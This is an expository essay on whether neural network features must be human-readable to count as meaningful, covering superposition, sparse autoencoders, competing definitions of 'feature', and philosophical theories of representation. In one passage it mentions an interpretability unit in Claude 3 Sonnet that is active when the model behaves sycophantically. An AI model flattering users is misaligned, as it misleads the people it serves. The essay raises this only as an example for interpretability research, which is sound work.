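# Must neural network representations be human-readable to be meaningful?

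## What is a feature, and when would it count as explained?

Mechanistic interpretability researchers explain what a trained neural network does by examining its internal states and the computations that link them. They usually explain it in terms of features, which are internal states that stand for something, such as a curve in an image or the French language in a passage of text. Researchers usually accept a feature once a person can say what it stands for. This practice bears on the old philosophical problem of what makes a brain state or a symbol represent one thing and not another. A network's state might have a meaning that no person can read, and a researcher might know exactly what a state does without having a word for it.

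### Neurons, directions and superposition

A neural network converts its input into numbers and passes them through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights, adds the results and often replaces a negative total with zero, an operation known as ReLU. The result is the neuron's activation for that input. A layer of 512 neurons produces 512 activations, which we can treat as a point in a 512-dimensional space called the layer's activation space. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors, but nobody decides in advance what any neuron should respond to, so researchers have to find out afterwards.

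Sometimes a feature is simply what a single neuron responds to. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of InceptionV1, an image classifier with neurons in its early layers that respond to curves. Researchers call a neuron that responds to one kind of thing monosemantic. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to things with no apparent connection. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

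Because of such neurons, researchers also look at directions. A direction is a fixed weighting of many neurons, and its strength is the sum of each neuron's activation multiplied by its weight. For example, using invented numbers, two neurons in a part of a network that allows negative activations might represent French text with the weights (0.8, 0.6) and academic citations with the weights (0.6, −0.8). A French passage at strength 5 gives the activations (4, 3), and a passage of citations at strength 5 gives (3, −4). A French passage full of citations gives the sum, (7, −1). Applying the French weights to that sum gives 0.8 × 7 − 0.6 × 1 = 5, and applying the citation weights gives 0.6 × 7 + 0.8 × 1 = 5. Neither neuron is specifically about French or citations, since both take part in representing each, but the weights recover both strengths exactly because the two directions are perpendicular.

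Two dimensions have room for only two perpendicular directions. Suppose the network also has to register computer code, with weights (−1, 0). Code alone at strength 5 gives (−5, 0). The French weights then return −4 and the citation weights −3, but a later ReLU turns both into zero, so there is no error. French text and code together, each at strength 5, give (−1, 3), and the readings for French and for code both come out at 1 instead of 5, which is called interference. If French and code seldom appear together, this error is rare, and the network has gained a third feature. This arrangement, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, is called superposition.

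Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce superposition without anyone designing it. They trained a tiny network to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were present most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Spaces with more dimensions can fit far more features, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

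Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of the field, that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, since they can also arise without it. Bricken and colleagues describe a network with a single on/off neuron and four equally common features, each of which calls for a different next word. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the network predicts that word perfectly and guesses among the other three, for an average loss (the error that training reduces) of about 0.8. If it fires for two features, the network always guesses between two words, and the loss falls to about 0.7. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, although no features are in superposition.

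### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions and the directions outnumber the neurons, someone has to find them. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activations of the first. It rewrites each list of activations x as a sum,

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …,

where b is a constant, each d is a direction from a large learned set, and each f is a number, zero or above, for how strongly that direction is present. Training penalises two things: the gap between x and the sum, and the total size of the f's. The second penalty drives most of the f's to zero, so that only a few directions describe any one input. Given enough activations from the two-neuron example, a well-behaved sparse autoencoder would return three directions, for French, citations and code.

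Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a language model with one layer of 512 neurons. They trained on 8 billion lists of activations, built sets of 512 to 131,072 directions, and did most of their analysis on a set of 4,096. A later Anthropic team built sets of up to about 34 million directions for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and thought even the largest was far from complete. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to reproduce that work's main results on an open model. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, they remark that nobody has said precisely what a complete set would be.

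Neither penalty rewards a direction for making sense to a person or depends on what the first network goes on to do with it. Bricken and colleagues could therefore use a direction's effects on the output as an independent check. The sparse autoencoder produces a list of candidate features without labels. People, or a language model when there are millions of directions, add the labels afterwards, normally by reading passages on which each direction is active. Ronge and colleagues note that labels made this way are based entirely on activations, not on the direction's influence on behaviour.

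### Competing definitions

Bricken and colleagues left open whether networks consist of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. Researchers also use "feature" both for a network's internal state and for what that state stands for. Philosophers call these the vehicle and the content, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) traces some of the field's misunderstandings to this double use.

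Elhage and colleagues used "feature" to refer to content, since they wrote of features "of the input". They found no definition that satisfied them and worked with three candidates. One counts any function of the input as a feature, which is too broad. "Cat" and "car" look like features, whereas "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" look like mixtures of them. A definition that treats all four alike doesn't capture whatever makes the same few properties appear in model after model.

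Another candidate definition restricts features to properties that people can understand. Elhage and colleagues found it striking that this definition fitted all their examples, but they hesitated because of AlphaFold, the network that predicts how proteins fold. If AlphaFold discovered some important chemical structure, they wrote, it "might not be something we initially understand". Under this definition, the structure would not be a feature when training ended, but it would become one years later when a biochemist worked it out, even though the network had not changed. Which features a network has should not depend on what biochemists know. The example is hypothetical, and Elhage and colleagues did not report an actual feature of this kind.

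The remaining definition in "Toy Models of Superposition", and the one the paper adopts, is that a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network will reliably dedicate a neuron. Curve detectors qualify because they appear in many kinds of vision models above a certain size. The definition doesn't depend on a human reader, and it presumably excludes mixtures such as "cat plus car". The paper acknowledges that the definition is slightly circular. It also suggests that even an arbitrarily large network may keep many of its features in superposition. Failing to find a dedicated neuron therefore doesn't show that a property isn't a feature, because a still larger network might have one. The definition can confirm that curves are a feature, but it helps little with the much more common features that researchers observe only in superposition.

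Later writers have not agreed on a definition, but several again require features to be interpretable by people. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define features as "any interpretable properties or characteristics encoded in neurons", and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes directions "corresponding to interpretable concepts". *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* (2025) includes the same condition, even though antibodies are proteins and Elhage and colleagues expected the condition to fail for proteins.

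Barez and colleagues use "feature" in two senses, only one of which requires a human-interpretable concept. In their text, a feature is any representation of such a concept. Their formal definition requires a geometric structure in activation space whose activation predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it, and they say that concepts in general "need not admit a natural human description". A direction for AlphaFold's unknown chemistry would therefore meet the formal definition but not the looser one. The most likely reason for the difference is that the looser wording describes what researchers actually study, since Barez and colleagues also note that there is little work on concepts foreign to people.

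In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) deliberately define features without reference to people, as the fundamental units of a network's representations that cannot be decomposed "into simpler independent factors". This definition excludes "cat plus car" and includes the unknown chemistry. They defend their non-human-centric perspective partly with adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a network misclassify them. On one interpretation, the network is responding to real patterns that people cannot see. But their definition requires someone to show that a unit is indivisible, and a failure to split it so far is weak evidence that it is.

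Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, require even less of a feature. They define it as "simply a subspace", meaning any line, plane or higher-dimensional slice through the space of a layer's representations. Further evidence is needed to determine whether it is interpretable or meaningful. This definition is nearly as permissive as "any function of the input", but that is no longer harmful, because calling something a feature now claims almost nothing about it.

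Choosing among these definitions cannot settle whether representations must be readable. If the definition of "feature" includes readability, then all features are readable by definition, and we need another word for any unreadable states that play the same role in the network. The substantive question is whether such states exist and what to say about them.

### Three standards for an explained feature

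Researchers who say they have explained a feature may have met any of three standards. The most familiar is readability, which means that a person can state the feature's content, or recognise it from examples, using concepts they already have. A causal standard requires interventions, in which a researcher sets the feature to a chosen value and checks that the output changes as expected. In an experiment that Ronge and colleagues retell, the Anthropic team turned up a "transit infrastructure" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet to five times its maximum and asked for the best way to a grocery store down the street. The model's advice changed from walking to walking across the bridge. The most demanding standard is knowing the feature's functional role, meaning what produces it and how it affects later processing and output.

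An intervention can succeed even when the functional role of the activations it changes remains unknown. Joshi and colleagues give the example of refusal in language models. If changing certain activations makes a model refuse a request, this shows only that the change produces refusals under the conditions tested. The model may ordinarily refuse through a different mechanism, and the change may not work on a new kind of prompt.

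Published criteria tend to combine the standards. Bricken and colleagues wanted to be able to interpret both when a feature is active and what it does downstream, and wanted the two interpretations to agree. Ronge and colleagues adopt a similar pair of conditions from the philosopher Timo Freiesleben. They count a feature as human-interpretable only if it responds reliably to a human concept and manipulating it changes that concept's part in the output. The textbook chapter in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) separates the standards. It defines a mechanistic explanation as an account of a network's internal variables and the causal routes between them, and sets four conditions: the account must identify particular places in the network, build the whole from its parts, predict the network's behaviour on new examples, and be testable by intervention. The definition does not mention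 a reader, and the chapter warns that a variable's meaning may match its human label only in part.

There is evidence that a feature can meet one of these standards and fail another. Hoang (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same active feature in many contexts and compared the resulting changes in the model's scores for the next word. Few features pushed those scores in a consistent direction, and features with clear descriptions could have weak or unexpected effects. Ronge and colleagues steered the open model Llama 3.1 with labelled features, but found that the results were sensitive to the layer, the strength of the intervention and the context. Both findings concern features that people can read but cannot reliably use. They provide little evidence about the opposite case, a state with well-understood effects but no readable content, which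 is the case that matters most to the argument over readability. Hoang comes closest to it in noting that choosing features by their activations can miss some that produce the desired change in output, though those features may still be readable.

The three standards test whether investigators have explained a state, not whether the state is meaningful. A state is meaningful if it represents something, which depends on the network, its history and its relation to the world rather than on what investigators know. Linear B tablets recorded Bronze Age palace accounts, so they were meaningful even while they remained unexplained, during the half-century between their excavation and Michael Ventris's decipherment of the script in 1952. Conversely, an engineer can fully understand a unit that puts out the same constant for every input, even though the unit represents nothing.

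The comparison with Linear B has a weak point. The scribes could read their own tablets, and their use of the signs gave the signs meaning. A network's internal states may never have had a reader of any kind. So if one of AlphaFold's states does represent a chemical structure that no biochemist has yet described, something other than a reader must give that state its meaning.

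## Which must be readable, the vehicle or the content?

A biochemist who wanted to read AlphaFold's unknown structure out of the network would have to find the state that represents it among a great many activations and work out what structure that state represents. The state is the vehicle and the structure is its content, just as the printed lines on a map are a vehicle and the territory is their content. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* gives the two different roles in an explanation. Vehicles cause one another and eventually the output. The content is the condition outside the network, such as a curve in a picture, that explains why this chain of causes accomplishes the task.

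Williams (2024), in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, collected examples from two influential papers that use "feature" for both the vehicle and the content. In a 2020 paper on circuits, Chris Olah and colleagues wrote that features "are connected by weights", which can only be true of parts of a network. They also described neurons that recognise "dog related features, including heads", where the features are parts of dogs. Elhage and colleagues usually meant the content, but they concluded that curve detectors "are a feature", even though a curve detector is part of the network.

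A complaint that a feature is unreadable may therefore concern either its content or its vehicle. In Williams's terms, a question about content is whether an image classifier represents dogs or only fluffy-looking things, and a question about vehicles is whether it does so with single neurons or directions, and in which layer. A researcher can answer either question without knowing anything about the other.

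### Four combinations

Readability, as defined earlier, applies to contents. A vehicle is a number or a pattern of numbers, so calling it readable can only mean that a person can easily find and follow it. A curve neuron is readable in both senses, because anyone can plot its activation and see that the images that activate it contain curves.

A representation's content can be easy to understand even when people can't read its vehicle. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) discusses a well-known example from Claude 3 Sonnet. The model's residual stream, the list of numbers it carries from layer to layer for each piece of text, has over 10,000 entries, and one direction through it appears to stand for the Golden Gate Bridge. The direction is active for mentions and pictures of the bridge, and when researchers amplified it, Claude talked about the bridge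 obsessively. Other bridges can activate it too, so the label may be slightly off, but the content is still easy to understand. Similarly, a direction over thousands of neurons for Arabic text would have ordinary content, even though nobody could identify that content by looking at the vehicle.

A change of coordinates can make this kind of state readable. In the earlier two-neuron example, a French passage full of citations gave the activations (7, −1), which have no obvious meaning. Measured along the French and citation directions, the same state is (5, 5). A sparse autoencoder does something similar on a huge scale. In the largest one for Claude 3 Sonnet, Chalmers reports, about 100 of the 34 million units are active at a time, and one unit represents the bridge. The new coordinates help only the observer. A network that stored its states in them would compute something else, because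 ReLU acts on each neuron separately and would turn (7, −1) into (7, 0) but leave (5, 5) unchanged.

Changing coordinates cannot give people a concept that nobody has. Imagine a protein network with one neuron that is active for exactly those proteins that contain some undescribed structure. The neuron would be easy to find and plot, but a biochemist who looked through the proteins might not see what they had in common. If the network spread the same content over thousands of neurons, she would have to find the direction first and would then be just as puzzled. The nearest real candidates are the units of the Claude autoencoder that Claude itself tried and failed to interpret. Chalmers says that just under half of the units were interpretable.

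A readable vehicle is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for readable content. Nobody can identify a vehicle's content just by inspecting the vehicle, because the relation between them is not one-to-one. *How-tests for consciousness and direct neurophenomenal structuralism* illustrates this with the content *red*, which ink, sound waves, chalk or firing neurons can all carry. Any good argument for a readability requirement has to be about contents.

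### No content, no words, or no words yet

If investigators can't find a description that fits an uninterpreted unit, the unit may have no content, its content may be impossible to put into words, or nobody may have found the right words yet. People use "unreadable" for all three cases. We would expect the investigators to fail in each case, so their failure alone does not favor one explanation over the others.

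The parts of a network may have no content. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, argues that the evidence does not justify a general belief that a network's units, layers and weights represent individual aspects of whatever the network models. He compares networks with a lattice gas, a simplified model of fluid flow on a two-dimensional grid. The model captures large-scale patterns of flow, although the grid lines correspond to nothing in a real fluid. Similarly, a network as a whole might get its answers right even if many of its parts represent nothing.

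Duede doubts that networks represent in the way scientific models do, by resembling or corresponding to their targets. He accepts that networks trivially contain representations in a functional sense, as internal patterns with identifiable effects on behaviour. He also says that the opacity of networks prevents us from directly confirming or ruling out representation of the first kind. His argument gives a reason not to assume that every unit has a content, but no reason to conclude that a particular unit has none just because it lacks a label.

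Failure so far to put a representation's content into words is also weak evidence that it can't be done. In *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, Shea (2003) retells an unpublished case in which researchers trained a network to tell photographs with camouflaged tanks from photographs without them. The network then failed badly on a new batch. The original tank photographs had all been taken in the morning and the others in the afternoon, and the network had become sensitive to the difference in light. "Morning light" is easy to put into words, but nobody had done so because they had been looking for tanks.

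Some contents probably can't be put into words but can still be meaningful. Chalmers's example is a mouse's map-like representation of places, which can be accurate or inaccurate although it is not built like a sentence. *Situated Neural Representations* goes further and argues that clauses such as "that the cat is on the mat" are generally inadequate for expressing what neural states represent, partly because those states do not enter into explicit inferences as sentences do. A drawing or a mathematical description may still express what such clauses cannot. Chalmers wants researchers to be open to propositions (things that can be true or false) that neither our language nor the system's own can express, and he suggests that recording them, even imperfectly, may require new notation. Whether a content "cannot be put into words" therefore depends on which words are available and whether other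 symbols count.

It is equally unsafe to assume that a unit represents something just because we can label it. The philosopher Nicholas Shea stresses in *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content* that correlations are everywhere. A single unit's activation correlates with a great many properties of the inputs, even before training, when the network may not represent anything. A persistent investigator can therefore usually find a label that fits one of these correlations. A theory of content must specify what else a state needs in order to represent something, but philosophers of all persuasions agree that correlation alone is not enough.

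### How to pick out a vehicle

An investigator may also fail to find a description because she is looking at the wrong vehicle. In *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems*, Shea (2007) urges researchers to be explicit about what kind of thing carries content in a network ("connectionist" is the older term for neural networks of this sort). He argues against the habit of assuming that single neurons carry it. Researchers who make that assumption look for what the inputs that activate a neuron have in common, and often end up with a list of alternatives, such as "cat faces or car fronts" for the neuron in InceptionV1. These lists also tend to differ between networks trained on the same task, so they do little to explain why all of those networks get it right.

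Sometimes a single neuron is too small a piece of a network to interpret on its own. Shea describes a network by Laakso and Cottrell that classified colours from 12 readings of reflected light. They scaled each reading to a number from 0 to 255 and wrote it as eight binary digits, with one input unit per digit, for 96 units in all. A reading of 211 becomes 11010011, and a reading of 212 becomes 11010100. The smallest possible change in brightness can therefore change three units, and the unit for the last digit depends only on whether the reading is odd or even. The eight units together give the brightness at one wavelength, but most of them have no content worth stating individually.

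Shea proposes that the vehicles in the layers between input and output are regions of activation space. When a trained network classifies its inputs correctly, the points in a layer's activation space often fall into clusters, and he counts every point in a cluster as an instance of the same vehicle. Engineers treat digital computers similarly when they ignore the exact voltage in a wire and count anything below some threshold as 0. The proposal builds on cluster analysis, an existing laboratory practice, and Shea cites Andy Clark's 1993 account of it. Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg applied cluster analysis in 1987 to NETtalk, a network that converted English text into phonemes, the individual sounds of speech. They paired each point with its nearest neighbour, then grouped the pairs with their nearest pairs, and continued until they had a complete tree. The tree's broadest division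 was between vowels and consonants, a distinction that NETtalk's outputs did not explicitly mark.

Shea does not mention readability among his reasons for choosing regions. He wants a vehicle that does not depend on the details of particular weights and activations, that could be part of how the network does its task, and that other networks trained on the task could share. He also wants it to help explain success on new inputs. Regions qualify partly because two nearby points give the next layer nearly the same numbers, so it will treat them similarly whatever its weights are. The activations for new inputs also often land in clusters that formed during training. If they land there because the new inputs share a relevant property with the training inputs, such as being vowels, that explains the network's success. If a consonant landed in the vowel cluster, the network would misrepresent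 it as a vowel and usually give the wrong output.

The content we read from a network can depend on whether we treat neurons, directions or regions as the vehicle. Suppose that photographs of buses give two neurons the activations (5, 0), photographs of clocks give (0, 5) and photographs of owls give (5, 5). If we read each neuron separately, one stands for "bus or owl" and the other for "clock or owl". If we read the two axes as directions that add up, an owl is a bus together with a clock. If we read regions, the contents are simply bus, clock and owl. To choose between these readings, we have to look at what the network does next. Suppose the next layer has three ReLU units that take the activations a and b and compute a − b, b − a and a + b − 7. A bus then gives (5, 0, 0), a clock gives (0, 5, 0) and an owl gives (0, 0, 3). Each kind of photograph activates a different unit, so regions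 are the better choice. If (5, 5) had instead activated both the bus unit and the clock unit, directions would have been better.

Regions suit classifiers like NETtalk, which put each input into one of a few groups. Regions look less suitable for a language model that has to represent French, citations and much else at the same time, because every combination would need its own region, whereas directions can be added together. Shea says that his theory does not extend to representations that combine the way concepts do.

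There may also be no single correct set of vehicles. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* describes feature splitting, in which sparse autoencoders produce many fine-grained directions or fewer coarse ones, depending on the experimenter's choices. Many researchers treat this as a defect that hides the true set. The paper notes that biologists study both cells and whole organisms without asking which is the real level, and suggests judging a decomposition by how well it supports explanation, prediction and intervention. On that view, a state might be unreadable at one level of detail and readable at another, and both judgments could be correct.

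Investigators may therefore be tempted to keep trying vehicles until one yields a readable content, but then the readability would be a product of the search. Requirements like Shea's offer some protection, because a candidate must be justified by what it explains. He admits a similar worry about his own evidence. Cluster analysis had found only comprehensible properties, and critics might say that investigators had looked only for those. He leaves the matter to further experiments.

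### Contents that need more than one word

Even with the right vehicle, a label can misstate the content by having the wrong form. "Vowel" names a property, but according to Shea, the content of NETtalk's vowel cluster is a complete claim, roughly that the present input is a vowel, which can be false. The state does not have separate parts for "the present input" and "is a vowel". Hurley (1998), in *Vehicles, Contents, Conceptual Structure, and Externalism*, identifies this as a dividing line between two schools. Classicists, who believe in a language of thought, hold that structure in a person's thoughts comes from matching structure in the vehicles, while connectionists allow that it may not. If the connectionists are right, an investigator cannot infer that a vehicle's content fits in one word just because the vehicle is simple.

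Chalmers thinks that most work on features stops at concepts, which represent things such as the Golden Gate Bridge or categories such as cats. But much of what matters about a system is which propositions it represents. If the labels "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system may be representing *Kill humans* or *Don't kill humans*. The system's attitude to a proposition also matters, since registering that an earthquake has happened is different from having an earthquake as a goal. Chalmers would like a complete record with entries of the form "judge, with credence 0.8, that if I move Qf8, I will win", where credence is a degree of belief. A list of active labels might contain "queen" and "winning" but leave out everything that distinguishes this entry from its opposite.

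The difficulty has a simple mathematical side. Let Sally be the vector (1, 0) and John the vector (0, 1). Their sum is (1, 1) whether Sally loves John or John loves Sally, so adding up the active concepts loses who loves whom. One remedy, among several that *Concepts as plug & play devices* reviews, is the tensor product, which multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other. Taking the lover first gives (0, 1, 0, 0) when Sally loves John and (0, 0, 1, 0) when John loves Sally. (The full version multiplies in a third vector for the relation of loving.)

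Some evidence suggests that language models have their own way of binding concepts together. Chalmers describes experiments in which Feng and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's activations. One probe detected names and another detected countries. A third found which name went with which country, because vectors that belong together share their values in a particular subspace. The researchers could then recover propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". The method works only in small artificial worlds, and only for kinds of proposition that the researchers choose in advance. Sparse autoencoders have no such restriction, but Chalmers thinks they could not possibly devote a unit to every proposition.

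A readable label for a unit may not state what the unit represents. Claude 3 Sonnet has a unit that is active when the model is being sycophantic, and "sycophancy" is a natural label for it. But a person can flatter others without thinking about flattery, or even having the concept, and Chalmers points out that the same could be true of the model. The label would then describe what the model is doing when the unit is active, but leave open what the unit represents, if anything. Another unit, which researchers labelled as marking unsafe code, may represent a whole proposition, that the code is unsafe. The two labels are equally easy to read, so we can't tell from their readability which of them states a content.

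Sentences may also be too narrow a form for recording what a network represents. One objection to Chalmers's programme is that belief and desire are crude categories from everyday psychology that may fit AI systems poorly. He replies that researchers can refine them, and he already counts map-like states and the simple goals of a thermostat as propositional attitudes in a generalised sense. This keeps the programme flexible but makes "readable" less definite. If a spatial diagram or a mathematical formula counts as a reading, investigators may be able to record and check content that can't be expressed in ordinary English.

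## What can give an internal state meaning if nobody reads it?

When investigators describe a state's content in English or in a diagram, they assume that the state already has that content. A theory of content explains why it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* introduces the problem with an example. Out of the corner of your eye, you see crumpled paper blowing down the street and take it for a cat. Your visual state has the content *cat*, but its target is the paper, so you have made an error. Many philosophers think that something can represent only if it can also misrepresent. A theory therefore has to explain why the state's content is *cat* and not *cat or crumpled paper*.

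The same problem arises for an image classifier. Suppose engineers train one to sort photographs into "dog" and "not dog", and in the training photographs every dog is fluffy and nothing else is. A state in a middle layer becomes active for exactly the photographs of dogs. After training, fluffy slippers also activate the state, and hairless dogs do not. The state is wrong in both cases if it represents dogs, but right in both if it represents only fluffy things.

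Philosophers have developed four main kinds of theory that bear on this question. According to three of them, a state's content depends on its relations to the world and to the processes that use it, so nobody has to read the state. According to the fourth, content depends on interpretation.

### Information and causes

The simplest theory is that a state represents whatever causes it. Both dogs and slippers cause the classifier's state, so its content would be *dog or slipper*, and the state would be correct when a slipper caused it. Any other cause would become part of the content in the same way, so the state could never be wrong. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) points out that the causal path from a dog to a neural activation also has many stages, such as the pattern of reflected light, and that it is unclear why one stage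 should be the content and not another. Under this theory, the classifier's state could represent the pixels just as well as the dog.

Fred Dretske's theory of representation starts from information. In his strict sense, a state indicates a condition, or carries information about it, if the condition is certain to hold whenever the state occurs, given suitable background circumstances. A ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door if only people ring doorbells in that neighbourhood. If squirrels began to ring them too, the ringing would no longer indicate that a person was there. As *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes, nothing can carry this kind of information about something false, so representing must be different from carrying information. Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. It acquires this function when learning or evolution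 recruits it to indicate something, and it can later fail to perform it.

This leaves the content of the classifier's state undetermined. Throughout training, the state indicated both that the photograph showed a dog and that it showed something fluffy, so training could have recruited it to indicate either. Dretske noticed a similar difficulty with ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets pull the bacteria towards magnetic north, which takes them down into sediment with little oxygen, where they can live. Someone with a bar magnet can draw them upwards instead, and they die. The magnets are in error if their function is to indicate low oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field.

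Dretske once held that a creature's internal states have determinate contents only if the creature can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing. Barry Loewer objected that all creatures stop learning when they die. A classifier also stops learning once its engineers freeze its weights.

A looser notion of information doesn't help. *Introduction to the topical collection 'locating representations in the brain'* (Robins and De Brigard, 2024) discusses the idea that a state represents whatever it makes more probable. Suppose that 80% of the new photographs that activate the classifier's state show dogs and another 15% show slippers. The probability of *dog* is then 80%, but the probability of *dog or slipper* is 95%. A list of alternatives is always at least as probable as each of its members, so a rule that favours high probability will favour contents like *dog or slipper*, which a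 theory needs to exclude.

Fodor's own theory appears to give a definite answer. Robins and De Brigard illustrate it with a hiker who has learned to recognise copperheads and mistakes a water snake for one. Water snakes trigger the hiker's concept only because copperheads do, and not vice versa, so the concept means *copperhead*. In the finished classifier, hairless dogs have no effect on the state, so dogs activate it only because fluffy things do, and its content would be *fluffy*. Critics reply that nobody has shown how to identify the dependence that matters without first assuming which causes are correct.

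### Functions and users

In teleological theories, a state's content comes from the functions of the systems that produce or use it. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why natural selection favoured hearts, so pumping is the heart's function.

Philosophers usually test these theories on a frog, which shoots out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. Ruth Millikan determines what the frog's visual state represents by looking at its "consumer", the system that uses the state. The frog's prey-catching system has helped frogs survive only when the state coincided with food, so she concludes that the state represents frog food. Karen Neander looks at the system that produces the state. A frog's eyes and visual pathways cannot detect nutrition, so selection cannot have favoured them for responding to it. Selection could favour them for responding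 to small, dark, moving things, so Neander concludes that the state represents those things.

These approaches disagree about what the classifier's state represents. The later layers turn the state into the answer "dog", and training strengthened that connection because the photographs showed dogs. An account like Millikan's therefore assigns the state the content *dog* and counts its response to a fluffy slipper as an error. But the earlier layers respond to fluffiness, and not to dogs that aren't fluffy. An account like Neander's therefore assigns the state the content *fluffy*. On that account, the state responds correctly to the slipper, and the error occurs when the later layers turn that response into "dog".

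Millikan's approach can give a state a content far removed from anything that activates it. Paul Pietroski imagined creatures called kimu, some of which inherit a state that red things cause. They enjoy the state, so they climb a hill every morning to see something red. This helps them survive because it keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley. On Millikan's theory, the state therefore means *fewer snorf this way*, even if no living kimu could recognise a snorf. Pietroski thought this was absurd. Millikan accepts it, and asks how else a tortoise could represent food, since nobody can see that something is nutritious. If she is right, an investigator who studies only the inputs that activate a state could miss its content entirely.

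Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) combines functions with information. As Harding (2023) explains in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Shea counts a component as representing a property when it carries correlational information about the property and this information helps to explain how the system performs a task that selection or learning has stabilised. This account seems to favour *dog*, because fluffiness helps the classifier only through its correlation with dogs. Still, an explanation of how the classifier told the photographs apart would have to mention fluffiness.

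All of these theories require a history that gives a system its functions, and neural networks did not evolve. Several teleological theorists allow learning to replace natural selection, and some would count any process that retains things because of their effects. Training fits that description fairly well, since it keeps weight changes that reduce error. But *Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, the abstract of a 2026 conference talk, says it is unclear whether training counts as the kind of learning that can ground representational functions.

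Robins and De Brigard describe another objection to requiring a history, which is that an exact replica of an animal, assembled from nothing, would seem to have representations even though it had no evolutionary past. Similarly, if a random number generator happened to produce the classifier's weights, the copy would sort photographs just as well as the original, but on a strictly historical theory its states would represent nothing, at least at first.

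### Structural correspondence

A map represents a region partly because the distances on it match the distances between towns. Robert Cummins has argued that internal states can represent in a similar way, through relations between them that match relations in the world, as have Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* mentions these theories as an alternative to methods based on information.

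On this view, the content of the classifier's state depends on how it relates to the network's other states. Suppose a poodle, a greyhound and a fluffy slipper each produce a point in activation space. If the poodle's point is 2 units from the greyhound's and 6 from the slipper's, the arrangement reflects the division between dogs and other things. If those distances are swapped, it reflects texture instead.

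However, many other things have the same structure. Three towns could be the same relative distances apart, but the classifier does not represent towns. Adding more photographs would rule out many of these alternatives, but any domain with the right relations would still fit. One remedy is to count only the correspondences that the system has adapted to exploit. Another, which Cummins appears to favour, is to use functions to determine what the states are aimed at. Both make structural theories depend on functions, which revives the dispute over whether the producer or the consumer matters.

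### Interpretation

Interpretationists hold that having a belief or a meaning is, roughly, being suited to a certain kind of interpretation. Daniel Dennett proposed that a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent that has them. Donald Davidson considered how an interpreter could work out an unknown language from the circumstances in which its speakers accept sentences, assuming they are mostly right. David Lewis imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and asked which beliefs, desires and meanings would best fit those facts.

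The strongest philosophical argument for a readability condition starts from the view that a state's content is whatever the best interpretation assigns to it. If that is right, unreadable content is impossible, because no state could have a content that no interpreter could assign. Requiring a state's content to be readable would then only be requiring the state to have some content.

The argument works only if the interpreter must be human, and that requirement has implausible consequences. What AlphaFold represents would depend on what biochemists know, as it would under the definition that limited features to what people understand. If biochemists worked out its hypothetical unknown structure and later forgot it, AlphaFold would presumably start to represent the structure and then stop.

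None of the three philosophers needs a human interpreter. No person could ever have all the physical facts about Karl, and Lewis was asking how those facts determine what Karl believes, not how anyone would find out. Davidson appealed to a fully informed interpreter. Dennett wrote that a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than listing them all, whether or not anyone can devise it. An ideal interpreter of this sort might have concepts that no person has. The condition would then exclude states with no systematic role, but it would not require the remaining states to be readable by us. (Davidson also argued against the idea of a language that nobody could translate, which would narrow the gap between the two kinds of interpreter.)

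Interpretationism also applies most naturally to whole agents, because its evidence is what a person says and does, and a single state in a middle layer doesn't say or do anything. An interpreter could treat the whole classifier as an agent that answers "dog" when shown slippers. The interpreter would then have to decide whether the classifier falsely believes that slippers are dogs or uses "dog" to mean *fluffy*. The assumption that speakers are mostly right favours *fluffy*, but the training photographs alone would fit both interpretations equally well. Either interpretation would concern what the classifier means by its answers, and might not assign any content to the state inside.

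### Harding's three criteria

Philosophers have not agreed on a theory of content. *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, a blog post, describes three colleagues who thought that nobody had properly solved the disjunction problem, although its author believed that Dretske, Millikan and Fodor had made important progress. Harding takes conditions that many of the theories share and turns them into tests that researchers can run on a network.

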